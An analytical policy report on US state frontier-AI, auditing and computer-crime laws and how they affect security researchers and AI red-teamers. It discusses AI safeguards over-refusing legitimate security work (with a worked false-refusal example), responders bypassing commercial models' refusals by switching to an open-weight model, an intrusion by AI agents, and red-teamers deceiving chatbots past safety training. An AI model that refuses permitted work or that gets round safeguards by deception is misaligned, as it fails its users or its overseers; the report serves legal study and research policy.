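Removing the legal protection was the most effective safeguard. A lenient audit may still impress customers or a jury, but it no longer defeats an injured person's claim. The original exchange was a poor one because the developer was guaranteed a benefit while the public received only a verifier's promise to be strict. Without the legal protection, though, developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding audit. Illinois avoided this problem by requiring large developers to undergo audits with no legal protection in return.

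### Who supported the final bills

In April 2025, SB 813 had few supporters besides Fathom and 21 individuals. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed it. By July 2026, the list of opponents kept by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer included the consumer lawyers or the coalition that had objected to the bill's legal defense, probably because that defense had been removed. Several AI safety groups supported the bill by then. Another, Encode, wanted legislators to appoint some members of the proposed commission, and McNerney agreed.

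The trade group TechNet remained opposed because it feared that rules would differ from state to state. The August amendments removed much of what businesses disliked, including the commission and the state standards, and clarified that audits were voluntary. The Business Software Alliance welcomed these changes but still considered the bill premature and its requirements for verifiers too weak.

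The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Senate, which had approved an earlier version 31 to 7, accepted the amendments 37 to 0. Removing the commission probably won over some of the remaining opponents.

AB 1405 changed in a similar way. Trade groups, including TechNet and the Chamber, had complained that AI auditors lacked professional standards and accountability. The final bill added more detailed rules on independence and let accountants rely on their existing standards.

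OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the committee's July list of SB 813's registered supporters, but both had reasons to favor the final bills. They had endorsed Illinois's compulsory audits, and California's laws required less of them. Developers covered by the Illinois law will need competent auditors from 2028, and California's designations could help them find some. Any developer that found the California system unsuitable could choose not to use it.

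Anthropic had a further reason, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, including their hacking ability. In an accompanying proposal, the company asked governments to publish standards for evaluators and consider licensing them, which is close to what SB 813 and AB 1405 do. OpenAI's position on SB 813 is harder to infer. The Business Software Alliance lists OpenAI as a member, but a trade group does not necessarily speak for all its members.

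### What security researchers gain

Neither law gives independent security researchers a right to test a model or protects them from lawsuits or account suspensions. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards is in the same legal position as before, unless the developer has hired her or agreed to the test.

The original SB 813 would have given security firms more work by letting verifiers train and certify "security vendors" to test models, including by red-teaming. The June 2026 version would have let independent experts submit safety standards to the commission. The signed act contains neither provision, though the agency must include AI safety experts in its working groups.

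A small security firm or university group could apply to become a verifier, but the act's definitions leave it unclear who qualifies. A verifier has to be an "AI auditor", which the act defines as someone who audits companies' internal controls for compliance with state law, yet another clause lets verifiers register without auditing compliance. The agency will have to decide whether a group that only tests models for dangerous hacking abilities qualifies.

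Ordinary security testing should not require registration under AB 1405, because looking for flaws in a model is different from auditing a company's compliance. It is less clear whether the act covers a nonprofit that, without being hired, investigates a developer's compliance with its SB 53 framework. The ban on unregistered audits could cover this work if read literally, but the act requires auditors to give the company a report, which suggests that legislators had hired auditors in mind.

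AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, but only if they report their own employer. That protection would not cover a red-teamer at an auditing firm who reported that a developer was hiding a dangerous test result. SB 1047 would have protected many contractors in that position.

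## The definition of a cyberattack in Connecticut and Michigan

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, is the only state frontier AI law that defines a cyberattack. Under its definition, accessing a computer counts as a cyberattack only if the access is unauthorized or exceeds the permission given. Michigan's HB 4668, which stalled in committee, was much broader, covering any cyberattack "assisted by" an AI model. Neither measure regulates security researchers, but the wording matters to them because a developer required to guard against cyberattacks may refuse requests from people who test systems with permission.

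### Three wordings

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June, refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", a phrase that seems to come from Illinois. In February 2025, Representative Daniel Didech filed HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which listed "a cyber-attack" among the critical risks that developers had to manage but did not describe the model's role in it. A month later, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) narrowed the clause by adding the phrase, although "assisted" can still cover a small contribution.

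Both bills also limit a developer's responsibility for what other people do. Harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely", a test that also appeared in an early version of New York's RAISE Act. In Illinois, this limit applies to every kind of incident. The Michigan bill instead includes it in the list of incidents, as if it were a fourth kind, though a court would probably read it as the same limit.

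California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois adopted that wording in the laws they eventually passed. Connecticut did too, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) adds a definition. Under it, a cyberattack must involve access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization, and it must impair the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

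| Subject | Michigan HB 4668, Illinois HB 3506 | California, New York, Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's role | Conducts or assists the attack | Acts with no meaningful human oversight | Acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Meaning of "cyberattack" | No definition | No definition | Unauthorized access that also impairs data or a system |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
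| Alternative threshold | More than $1 billion in damage | More than $1 billion in damage | More than $1 billion in damage |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Not required |

The second part of Connecticut's definition leaves out break-ins that only copy data. If an AI agent copied ten million patient records and changed nothing, the break-in would not be a cyberattack because it would not have impaired the records' integrity or availability. It might still count as theft, which the act lists separately, but copying does not fit the traditional idea of theft well because the owner keeps the original.

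New Jersey's pending A 5275 and S 4446 do not mention cyberattacks, according to disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. They cover autonomous conduct that would be a crime, with a threshold of 25 deaths. That wording probably excludes authorized tests even without a definition of a cyberattack, like the crime requirement in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed.

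### A tester, a scanner and an intruder

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example hires a penetration tester and signs a contract listing the machines she may attack. She asks a model to interpret a network scan and write code that exploits a flaw. California's definition does not cover her work, because she directs the model herself. Connecticut's definition excludes it for the same reason and because the hospital gave permission.

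Michigan's wording is less clear. The model plainly assists her, and disclose.io correctly objects that the sentence does not mention who authorized the access. But people ordinarily use "cyberattack" for a hostile or illegal intrusion, so a court would probably not apply the term to a test that the hospital ordered and paid for.

If the tester leaves an AI scanner to probe the network overnight unattended, Michigan's wording probably excludes this too, for the same reason. California's oversight condition no longer clearly helps her. She could argue that setting the scanner's limits beforehand and reading its log in the morning is meaningful oversight, but if a court disagreed, she would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack". In Connecticut, the hospital's permission keeps the scan outside the definition as long as the scanner stays on the listed machines. If it enters a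 supplier's network and crashes a server, it has exceeded its authorization and impaired a system, and the definition has no exception for honest mistakes.

Michigan's definition covers the original attacker, who directs a model step by step through the hospital's network. The California and Connecticut wording probably excludes him because he supervises the model. Connecticut's definition distinguishes well between authorized and unauthorized access, but only when the model works more or less alone.

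| Conduct | Michigan HB 4668 | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester directs a model under a signed contract | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scanner works alone on an authorized job | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered if it stays within its permission |
| Intruder directs a model | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Intruder leaves an agent to work alone | Covered | Covered | Covered if it impairs data or a system |

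These answers matter only if the harm could reach the statutory thresholds. A test that crashes the hospital's booking system for an afternoon falls far below them. Even after a disaster, these measures would impose their duties and penalties on the developer.

None of the measures makes a researcher liable, and none contains a safe harbor for security research that uses a frontier model. Despite Connecticut's definition, a developer may still treat an authorized test as misuse and close the tester's account. HB 4668's exclusion for evaluating a foundation model covers tests of the model itself, but not the use of the model to test a hospital's network.

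Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, would create new felonies, with mandatory prison sentences, for the criminal use, development or distribution of AI systems, according to the Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank in Michigan. Because the bill is about criminal use, it should pose little risk to authorized testers, but it might pose more to researchers who look for flaws in someone's system without permission.

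### From a listed risk to a refused request

Disclose.io accepts that ordinary vulnerability research falls far below the thresholds, but it is concerned about how developers comply. A developer cannot wait for 50 deaths to find out whether its model is dangerous, so it has to assess and control the abilities that could lead to them. Penetration testers use the same abilities. The argument has five steps, which rest on different kinds of authority.

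| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The law lists cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk | Statute |
| The developer writes a safety framework that addresses this risk | Statute, except in Connecticut |
| The developer adopts safeguards | Partly statute |
| The safeguards block legitimate requests as well as attacks | Federal guidance |
| The developer refuses more than it would have without the law | Inference |

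The concern about abilities is reasonable because HB 4668 would require a developer to publish, for each type of critical risk, an assessment of whichever of its models would be most dangerous without safeguards. The developer would have to update the assessment whenever a different model became the most dangerous. A model's skill at writing attack code would therefore be relevant even if nobody had ever misused the model.

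Disclose.io also attributes the safeguards to the statutes, which is only partly right. HB 4668 would require a developer to describe "any safeguards" it uses and then follow its own document, but it does not prescribe particular safeguards. A developer could comply by writing that it checks testers' identities and lets them proceed. The bill would also let a developer leave out models that pose a limited risk if it explained how it identified them.

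The guidance is the second draft of AI 800-1, a voluntary guide to managing the misuse of foundation models, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2025. NIST has not issued a final version. Appendix E, which disclose.io quotes, says that developers may not be able to tell security research from an attacker's work "without additional context". It suggests training models to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring accounts, and giving verified organizations access to a model's bug-finding abilities before other users. The draft is good evidence that safeguards can stop legitimate work, but it does not show that state laws make the problem worse.

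Disclose.io labels that final step an inference. It is plausible because a company lawyer reviewing an ambiguous request can cite a law that names cyberattacks, but no comparable law in favor of helping the tester.

But no state now has both the broad wording and a duty to publish a safety framework. Disclose.io says that Connecticut's law requires a framework, but Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* explains that its frontier provisions impose no public disclosure duties and deal only with whistleblowers. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is the most precise, but it has the least effect on how developers treat their customers because its role is to help determine which dangers an employee can report without retaliation. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1,000 each, and the attorney general can also seek a court order.

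Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 have the broadest wording, but neither is law. California already requires large developers to have frameworks, and laws in New York and Illinois will require them from January 1, 2027. All three laws use the wording about human oversight, which excludes a tester who types her own requests, so the argument is stronger for autonomous scanners than for people using a model as an assistant.

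A developer's lawyer could also have cited two provisions of HB 3506 in favor of helping researchers. One allowed a court to weigh the benefits of a developer's conduct against the risk when judging whether the developer took reasonable care. The other, in the bill's findings, describes actions that make research easier for "artificial intelligence safety and security researchers" as an important benefit to society. That phrase might have meant only people who study AI systems, but the benefits a court could weigh were not limited to helping them. Michigan's bill borrowed much of the Illinois text but neither provision.

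### Evidence of refusals

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a request for attack code usually doesn't show who owns the target or whether the owner agreed to the attack. Even if the penetration tester pastes her contract into the conversation, the developer can't distinguish it from a criminal's forgery without contacting the hospital.

Even an accurate filter produces many mistaken refusals when most users are honest. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests for attack code, 100 of them from criminals. Its filter blocks 90 percent of the criminals' requests and 5 percent of the others. It stops 90 criminal requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about 85 percent of its refusals are mistaken. The developer may still consider the filter worthwhile if one successful attack would do far more damage than hundreds of delayed tests.

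In the best-known recent example, Hugging Face's responders first tried to use commercial frontier models to analyze the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents. According to disclose.io, the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers. Their authorization was not in real doubt, since they were examining an attack on their own company. Forensic work often involves showing a model the intruder's commands, and a filter may misclassify this as a request to carry them out.

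The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, even in an emergency. It does not show how often this happens, or that a state law played any part. Disclose.io cites the incident to argue that the filters came before the laws, saying that it happened before most of the measures existed. But by then California's law had been in force for six months, and the governors of New York, Connecticut and Illinois had signed theirs. The filters may well be older than the laws, but this incident cannot prove it.

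Better evidence would be a comparison of how often the same developer refused the same security requests before and after a law took effect, or records of its internal discussions of compliance. In August, Disclose.io was still asking researchers to send in accounts of refusals during authorized work. Even a measured increase in refusals would be hard to attribute to one statute, because models became much better at hacking over the same period and the fear of negligence suits also encourages caution.

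If defenders can switch to an open-weight model when a commercial one refuses, as Hugging Face did, the refusal delays them but does not stop them. Attackers can make the same switch, so a refusal also gives less protection than it appears to. How much the refusal hinders either group depends on how much better the commercial model is. A law that discouraged developers from publishing capable open-weight models would take this option away from both groups.

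### Vetted access

A developer that knows more about its users can refuse fewer legitimate requests. Identity checks, such as those in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, are based on this idea. Disclose.io reports that several developers voluntarily run programs for outside researchers. Practice 6.4 of the NIST draft goes further and recommends support for vetted researchers and a safe harbor for outsiders who study a model's safety in good faith.

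However, Connecticut's definition depends on the system owner's permission, which an identity check cannot establish. A well-known consultant could use her verified account to attack a company that never hired her, while an unknown hobbyist might be testing a server she owns. Verification still makes misuse less likely because the developer knows whom to report.

A program could require more, such as confirmation from the hospital and a list of the machines the tester may attack. These requirements would be practical for a three-week, $50,000 contract but tedious for someone who wants help understanding one suspicious file. A researcher studying software that thousands of companies use could not meet them, because there is no single system owner to ask.

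Disclose.io worries most about independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. If verified organizations get access to a model's bug-finding abilities first, as the NIST draft suggests, independent researchers have to wait. A short delay may be justified because it lets software makers fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. That justification weakens as the months pass, especially if rival models with the same abilities are already available.

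### Disclose.io's three proposals

Disclose.io first asks legislators to include authorization in the definition of a cyberattack, as Connecticut did. The proposal is sound and would take almost no protection away from the public, since real attackers do not have permission. It would remove the doubt about Michigan's wording and about autonomous scanners in the California family of laws. Legislators should avoid copying the second half of Connecticut's definition, because it could exclude data theft. The change would help testers less in practice than on paper, because a developer would still have to find out whether the access was authorized.

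The second proposal is a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test. Disclose.io admits that the laws already require no such thing, but argues that the sentence would still help because a developer's lawyer could cite it when an auditor asked why the company allowed these requests. This argument is realistic about how companies behave, and it suits a state such as Illinois, where audits will begin in 2028.

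The sentence would apply only if the research really was authorized, so a developer deceived by a forged contract could not rely on it. Since that is the mistake developers fear, legislators could extend the sentence to cover users whom the developer reasonably believed had permission. This would not protect careless developers, and injured people could still sue for negligence. Developers could also still refuse to serve such users, as any private company may.

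The third proposal requires no legislation. Developers would publish their policies on research access and explain what they mean by "vetted", so that people without an institution could qualify. This is probably the most useful proposal, because it addresses the decision that blocks a request. A developer could accept a record of responsibly reported flaws, or a client's confirmation for a single job, instead of an employer's letter. Publishing the rules would also show impostors what to fake, so the developer would have to keep some of its checks secret. A developer could also end a voluntary program at any time, without the legislative action needed to change a statutory definition.

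### Connecticut's law and the stalled bills

Connecticut's legislature passed the bill, SB 5, on May 1, 2026, and Lamont signed it on May 27, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed it at a hearing in March. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group asked Lamont to veto the bill in a letter on May 7, warning that it could create "a fragmented regulatory environment".

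The objection is stronger against the act as a whole than against its frontier provisions. The 74-page act also covers companion chatbots, automated hiring decisions, AI subscriptions and social media. Its rules for frontier developers use California's thresholds, and Davis Polk finds that the whistleblower protections largely mirror California's. The states define a cyberattack differently, but this should add very little work for developers because they do not have to write a framework based on the definition.

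Michigan's HB 4668, which had supporters in both parties, would have required large developers to have safety protocols and yearly audits. It would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its duties on protocols, reports and audits, but not for failing to prevent an attack. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) overstates the bill's reach by describing it as making technology companies liable for preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks.

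The Mackinac Center argued that the bill would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. But moving a laboratory would not in itself avoid the bill's duties, because its definition of a large developer does not depend on where the company works. The definition covers only companies that spent at least $100 million on computing power for foundation models in the previous 12 months, which leaves out nearly all startups.

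A House committee reported the bill favorably on September 11, 2025, according to LegiPlex, but the full House did not vote on it. The latest action in LegiList's *HB 4668* is a referral to the Communications and Technology Committee on March 19, 2026. The bill's starting date, January 1, 2026, had already passed by then.

HB 4668 will almost certainly not pass this term. *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window* (Begay and Jackson, 2026) reported that the House's chance to advance its own bills effectively ended in the first week of December. CBS News' *Michigan poised to overhaul mobile home laws amid private-equity purchases* described the week of December 14 as the legislature's expected last. *Michigan Legislature running out of time to pass housing bills* (Jackson, 2026) reported that bills that do not pass by then have to start again next year. If Lightner or anyone else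 reintroduces the bill, they could easily add a definition of "cyberattack".

Illinois's HB 3506 got slightly further. A House committee approved it 7 to 4 in March 2025, but it returned to the Rules Committee on April 11 without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). The only change since then was a new co-sponsor in January 2026. The bill's sponsor, Didech, later sponsored SB 315 in the House, so the legislature has in effect replaced his bill with one that has a narrower cyberattack clause.

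Massachusetts might still enact a frontier AI law. The House and Senate passed different versions of an economic development bill, H 5576 and S 3228, and sent them to a conference committee on July 30, 2026. The committee was still working on them on August 24, according to disclose.io. The Senate's version contains the frontier AI sections, which use California's wording on cyberattacks. A separate frontier AI bill before the Legislature uses the same wording.

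If the conference committee keeps the Senate's sections, Connecticut's authorization language would be more useful in Massachusetts than it is in Connecticut. The Senate text requires an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, so evaluators would have to decide several times a year what counts as a cyberattack. With a clear definition, they would know to exclude authorized tests.

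## Georgia's 2018 hacking bill and legal protection for researchers

The frontier AI laws impose duties on developers, but a state can also regulate researchers directly by deciding which computer access is a crime. Georgia's legislature tried to do this in 2018 when it passed SB 315, which is unrelated to the Illinois law of the same number. The bill would have made it a crime to access a computer without authority, even if the person took nothing and did no damage. Governor Nathan Deal vetoed it on May 8 after security professionals and technology companies objected. The bill did not mention AI, but people who test AI systems today are subject to similar laws on computer access.

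### The proposed crime

Attorney General Chris Carr, whose office worked on the bill, said Georgia was one of only three states where people could legally get into a computer as long as they disrupted, altered or stole nothing (Georgia Attorney General's Office, *Carr Applauds Passage of Georgia Cybersecurity Bill*, 2018). The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already prohibited unauthorized access, so the gap was only in state law.

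The bill came after Logan Lamb, a security researcher, accessed voter records at Kennesaw State University, which housed the state's election center. A lawyer in Carr's office told senators that people were asking "why isn't this guy getting arrested?", according to WABE's *Ga. Senate Passes Bill Criminalizing ‘Unauthorized Computer Access’*.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 315* covered anyone who intentionally accessed a computer or network "with knowledge that such access is without authority". The offense was a misdemeanor with up to a year in jail, as Nadler (2018), in *Georgia governor vetoes cybercrime legislation*, reported. There were four exceptions:

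- members of the same household;
- access for "a legitimate business activity";
- "active defense measures" designed to prevent or detect unauthorized access;
- violations of terms of service or user agreements.

Suppose a volunteer notices that changing one digit in the address of a hospital's patient portal opens another patient's record. She opens two more records to confirm the flaw, then reports it to the hospital. Under Georgia's bill, a prosecutor could have argued that she knew she lacked authority to see those records. A penetration tester with a contract would have been safe because the hospital had authorized the work. The volunteer would have needed one of the exceptions, and the one for "business activity" does not obviously cover unpaid work.

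### The objections to the bill

EFF (2018), a digital rights group, published a letter to Deal from more than 50 security specialists, academics and business owners. They wrote that the bill left "legitimate business activities" undefined, so academics and unpaid researchers could not know whether it covered them. The signers included the leaders of HackerOne, which connects organizations with outside hackers who look for flaws.

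The uncertainty also affected companies that benefit from independent research. Xavier Ashe, president of an Atlanta security firm, said he routinely hired researchers who also did their own research outside any contract. WABE's *Bill Criminalizing ‘Unauthorized Computer Access’ Concerns Security Experts* quotes him as saying this work left the researchers "exposed to prosecution".

Parts of the bill were less hostile to researchers. EFF called the exception for terms of service violations a major concession, one it had sought for years in federal law. The security company Rapid7 (2018) thought that this exception and the one for business activity were imperfect but improved on the federal statute. Its main complaint was about active defense.

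The bill did not define "active defense", which often means hacking back, or breaking into a suspected attacker's computer. Rapid7 gave the example of a company searching someone else's computer for stolen passwords. The bill's exception for active defense did not require a prior attack or limit companies to defending their own networks. Even a controversial bill in Congress to allow hacking back defined the measures it covered and provided for some government oversight.

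Google and Microsoft objected only to this exception. According to CyberScoop's *Google and Microsoft ask Georgia governor to veto ‘hack back’ bill*, they argued in a letter that it "broadly authorizes the hacking of other networks" and that companies could abuse it to harm competitors. The letter did not cover the risk to researchers.

The companies somewhat overstated the legal change. Rapid7 acknowledged that Georgia might not have prohibited this kind of hacking before the bill, since the exception applied only to the new crime. Federal law would still have prohibited it, as would other Georgia laws if the company damaged or stole anything. But under the bill, the volunteer who reported the hospital's flaw could have gone to jail, while a company that broke into her computer to see what she had found might have claimed an exception.

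Some legislators argued at a House hearing that the active defense exception could protect researchers too. The volunteer could have said that she was trying to prevent unauthorized access. The sponsors worried that criminals would take advantage of a broad exception for research, and Rapid7 considered that concern reasonable. But the active defense exception they chose was vaguer than a research exception needed to be, and a criminal could have claimed it just as easily.

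### The veto

The bill passed the Senate 42 to 7 and the House 107 to 63. Everyone who contacted the governor's office about it afterward opposed it, according to emails obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. More than 80 people signed the emails.

In his veto statement (Georgia Governor's Office, *Deal issues 2018 veto statements*, 2018), Deal accepted the aim of protecting private information but wrote that the bill might "inadvertently hinder" the ability of government and industry to prevent breaches. He also mentioned national security and Georgia's importance to the industry, including as a home of the US Army Cyber Command. He asked legislators to work with security professionals and the police on a new policy.

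In his statement, Deal blamed "certain components" of the bill without identifying them, so we can't be certain whether he mainly wanted to protect researchers or prevent hacking back. Both objections fit his reasoning, and he did not reject the idea of a law against unauthorized access.

### State laws on computer access

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington Cybercrime Act* (2016) had already dealt with researchers more clearly. It makes computer trespass a crime but excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access without authorization. The act defines such research as accessing a system solely to test, investigate, identify or correct a security flaw in good faith. Researchers must also do the work, and use what they learn, primarily to promote security or safety.

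Washington State's act would probably protect the volunteer, because it does not require researchers to have a contract, an employer or a university post. Its definition of security research is also slightly broader than the Justice Department's, which requires researchers to work in a manner designed to avoid harm. A careless test that crashed the hospital's portal might still fit the state's definition, although the hospital could sue the researcher for negligence.

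| Conduct | Georgia's vetoed bill | Washington's act |
|---|---|---|
| A tester works within a contract with the system's owner | Not a crime | Not a crime |
| A volunteer gets past an access barrier to confirm a flaw, then reports it | Possibly a crime | Not a crime if she acted solely for good-faith research |
| A company breaks into a suspect's computer to look for stolen passwords | Possibly exempt as active defense | Probably a crime |
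| A user breaks a chatbot's terms of service | Not a crime on that basis | Not a crime on that basis |

The last row matters most to people who test AI models. A researcher who tries to trick a chatbot into planning an attack usually has an account and permission to enter prompts. She may be violating the company's usage policy, but she isn't hacking its computers in the ordinary sense. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that someone allowed to access a computer does not violate the federal statute merely by using it for an improper purpose.

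State courts need not follow that decision when interpreting their own laws. In *Commonwealth v. Wallace* (2024), Virginia's Supreme Court held that depositing forged checks at an ATM could be computer fraud, because the bank customer had used the machine "without authority" even though she was allowed to use it for ordinary banking. Geiger and Chopra, in *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law*, argue that the ruling makes any unauthorized use of a computer a state hacking crime and could expose good-faith researchers to prosecution and lawsuits. They add that Missouri, Iowa and Maryland also have broad laws that do not distinguish researchers from criminals.

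Their reading of *Wallace* goes too far. Regulatory Oversight explains that the fraud offense applies only when someone uses a computer without authority to commit one of several listed crimes, and testing a chatbot's safeguards is not fraud or theft. Virginia's separate trespass offense, in the Code of Virginia's *Computer trespass; penalty*, requires either malicious intent or "intentionally deceptive means" used without authority.

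The reference to deception could still cause trouble for a red-teamer. Many tests of AI models involve lying to the model, for example by claiming to be a hospital's security chief. Virginia's trespass offense covers causing a computer to "malfunction", and a prosecutor might apply that word to a model that acts against its safety training. That would be an aggressive interpretation, since a chatbot is not deceived in the way a bank clerk is. But a researcher in Virginia would have to argue about the meaning of the statute's words, without an exemption like Washington's to point to.

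### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that this policy applies only if the evidence shows that the person's conduct was good-faith research and that she intended it to be. A thief who reports a flaw only after the police find him would not be protected by the policy.

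The policy instructs prosecutors but doesn't change the law. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* quotes the department's statement that nobody may rely on the policy to create a right "enforceable at law". The volunteer could not get a charge dismissed by showing that it violated the policy. A future attorney general could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

It does not protect researchers from state prosecutors or private lawsuits. The federal statute lets some victims sue, and Ahn and Contarino (2022) warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* that researchers could still face civil liability. The hospital could therefore sue the volunteer even if federal prosecutors agreed she had done the right thing.

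Geiger and Chopra report that the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, has urged state attorneys general to adopt similar charging policies. These would be much easier to obtain than new statutes because no legislature would have to vote. But they would have the same weakness as the federal policy, and local prosecutors might not have to follow them. Washington's exemption protects researchers better because it is part of the crime's definition, so a court has to apply it.

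### The copyright exemption

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. A researcher could violate it without copying anything illegally. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can approve temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights.

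There is already an exemption for good-faith security research, but it is explicitly not a defense under other laws, so a researcher who satisfies it may still violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is also uncertain how far "security" extends to AI. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data exposes a security flaw, but one that makes it produce racist answers may not.

In the last round of rulemaking, supporters asked for an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and academic researchers filed supporting comments, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The government rejected the request in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)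 reported.

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, acknowledged that the subject was important. But according to Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, she concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their platforms, not from copyright law, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns".

She was right that a copyright exemption could not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account, which was the largest problem. But it could have removed one threat from a company lawyer's letter, which would have helped researchers who cannot afford a lawsuit. The refusal also did not establish that tricking a chatbot violates Section 1201.

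The next round began on June 9, 2026, when the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) asked for petitions. Petitions were due on August 24, and written comments on renewing existing exemptions were due on September 28. The office published its proposed rules on October 28, and the final rules are due in 2027. Disclose.io urged researchers who use frontier models to describe that work in their comments, because the Register decides only on the evidence submitted. If the office does not approve an exemption for AI research in this round, supporters will probably have to wait until 2030 for another chance.

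### What companies' terms allowed in 2024

Perlmutter's point about platform control fits the restrictive terms of service that Longpre and colleagues had found at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies in March 2024. The group knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image-generation company, suspended researchers most often. It repeatedly closed the accounts of an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. Such suspensions could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

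Some companies already had legal safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That makes their safe harbors much less valuable, because a researcher most needs protection when the company is angry about what she has published.

When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument in a commercial dispute, not in a lawsuit against an academic, but researchers could reasonably worry that a company would make the same claim against them.

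Longpre and colleagues also reported that some researchers shared their results only with close colleagues, and that some had reason to study less sensitive problems to avoid trouble. These observations came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so they do not show how common such behavior was. They also leave out anyone the rules had deterred completely, so they could understate the problem.

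After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI expanded its safe harbor to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although some ambiguity remained about what it covered.

### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version of this promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. HackerOne had published a similar framework for ordinary software in 2022.

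The first promise is legally the most important, because liability under computer-crime laws generally depends on whether the owner gave permission. If an AI company announces in advance that it authorizes a kind of test, a prosecutor will have trouble proving that a researcher who followed the rules lacked authority. The framework can therefore reduce a researcher's criminal risk, even though a private company cannot grant immunity from prosecution. The framework could help researchers in both Virginia and Washington.

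The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it would not cover the volunteer if she used a model to examine the hospital's portal. The promise of "limited" exceptions to the terms of service is also weaker than the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, under which companies would reinstate accounts they had wrongly suspended and let researchers appeal.

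Adoption is voluntary, and only HackerOne's customers can use the framework. Anthropic is a customer, but that does not mean it has adopted the framework. HackerOne also sells AI testing, so it has a commercial reason to make such testing easier. That doesn't make the promises less useful to researchers, but independent evidence of which companies have adopted them, and how those companies treat unwelcome findings, would be more useful than the announcement.

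Longpre and colleagues had suggested letting universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get access, so that a company could not favor researchers it liked. Each organization would have vouched for its own researchers and taken responsibility for any misuse. Under HackerOne's framework, the company decides. This is simpler to set up and doesn't require researchers to belong to an institution, but it gives them less protection from a company that dislikes criticism.

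### Defenses for companies that test their own systems

Some state AI laws encourage adversarial testing by giving companies a defense if they find their own violations. Texas's HB 149, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as deliberately encouraging people to commit crimes. Colorado's original AI act of 2024, which the legislature rewrote in 2026, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and medical care. Neither law was limited to frontier models.

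| Subject | Texas's HB 149 | Colorado's original act |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of finding the violation that count | Testing, including red-teaming; feedback from others; state guidelines; internal review | Adversarial testing or red-teaming; feedback the company encouraged; internal review |
| Whether the company has to fix the violation | Not as part of this defense, though the state must first give it 60 days to do so | Yes |
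| Whether it has to follow a recognized risk-management framework | Only if it relies on internal review | Yes |
| Who can use the defense | A defendant sued by the attorney general | A defendant sued by the attorney general |

Protecting a company that finds its own violations is sensible, because it might otherwise avoid looking for violations that the state could use against it. Colorado's version was better designed because it required the company to fix what it found, whereas the Texas defense depends on how the company discovered the violation. Texas also protects a company if another person used its system in a prohibited way, which goes well beyond rewarding companies for testing.

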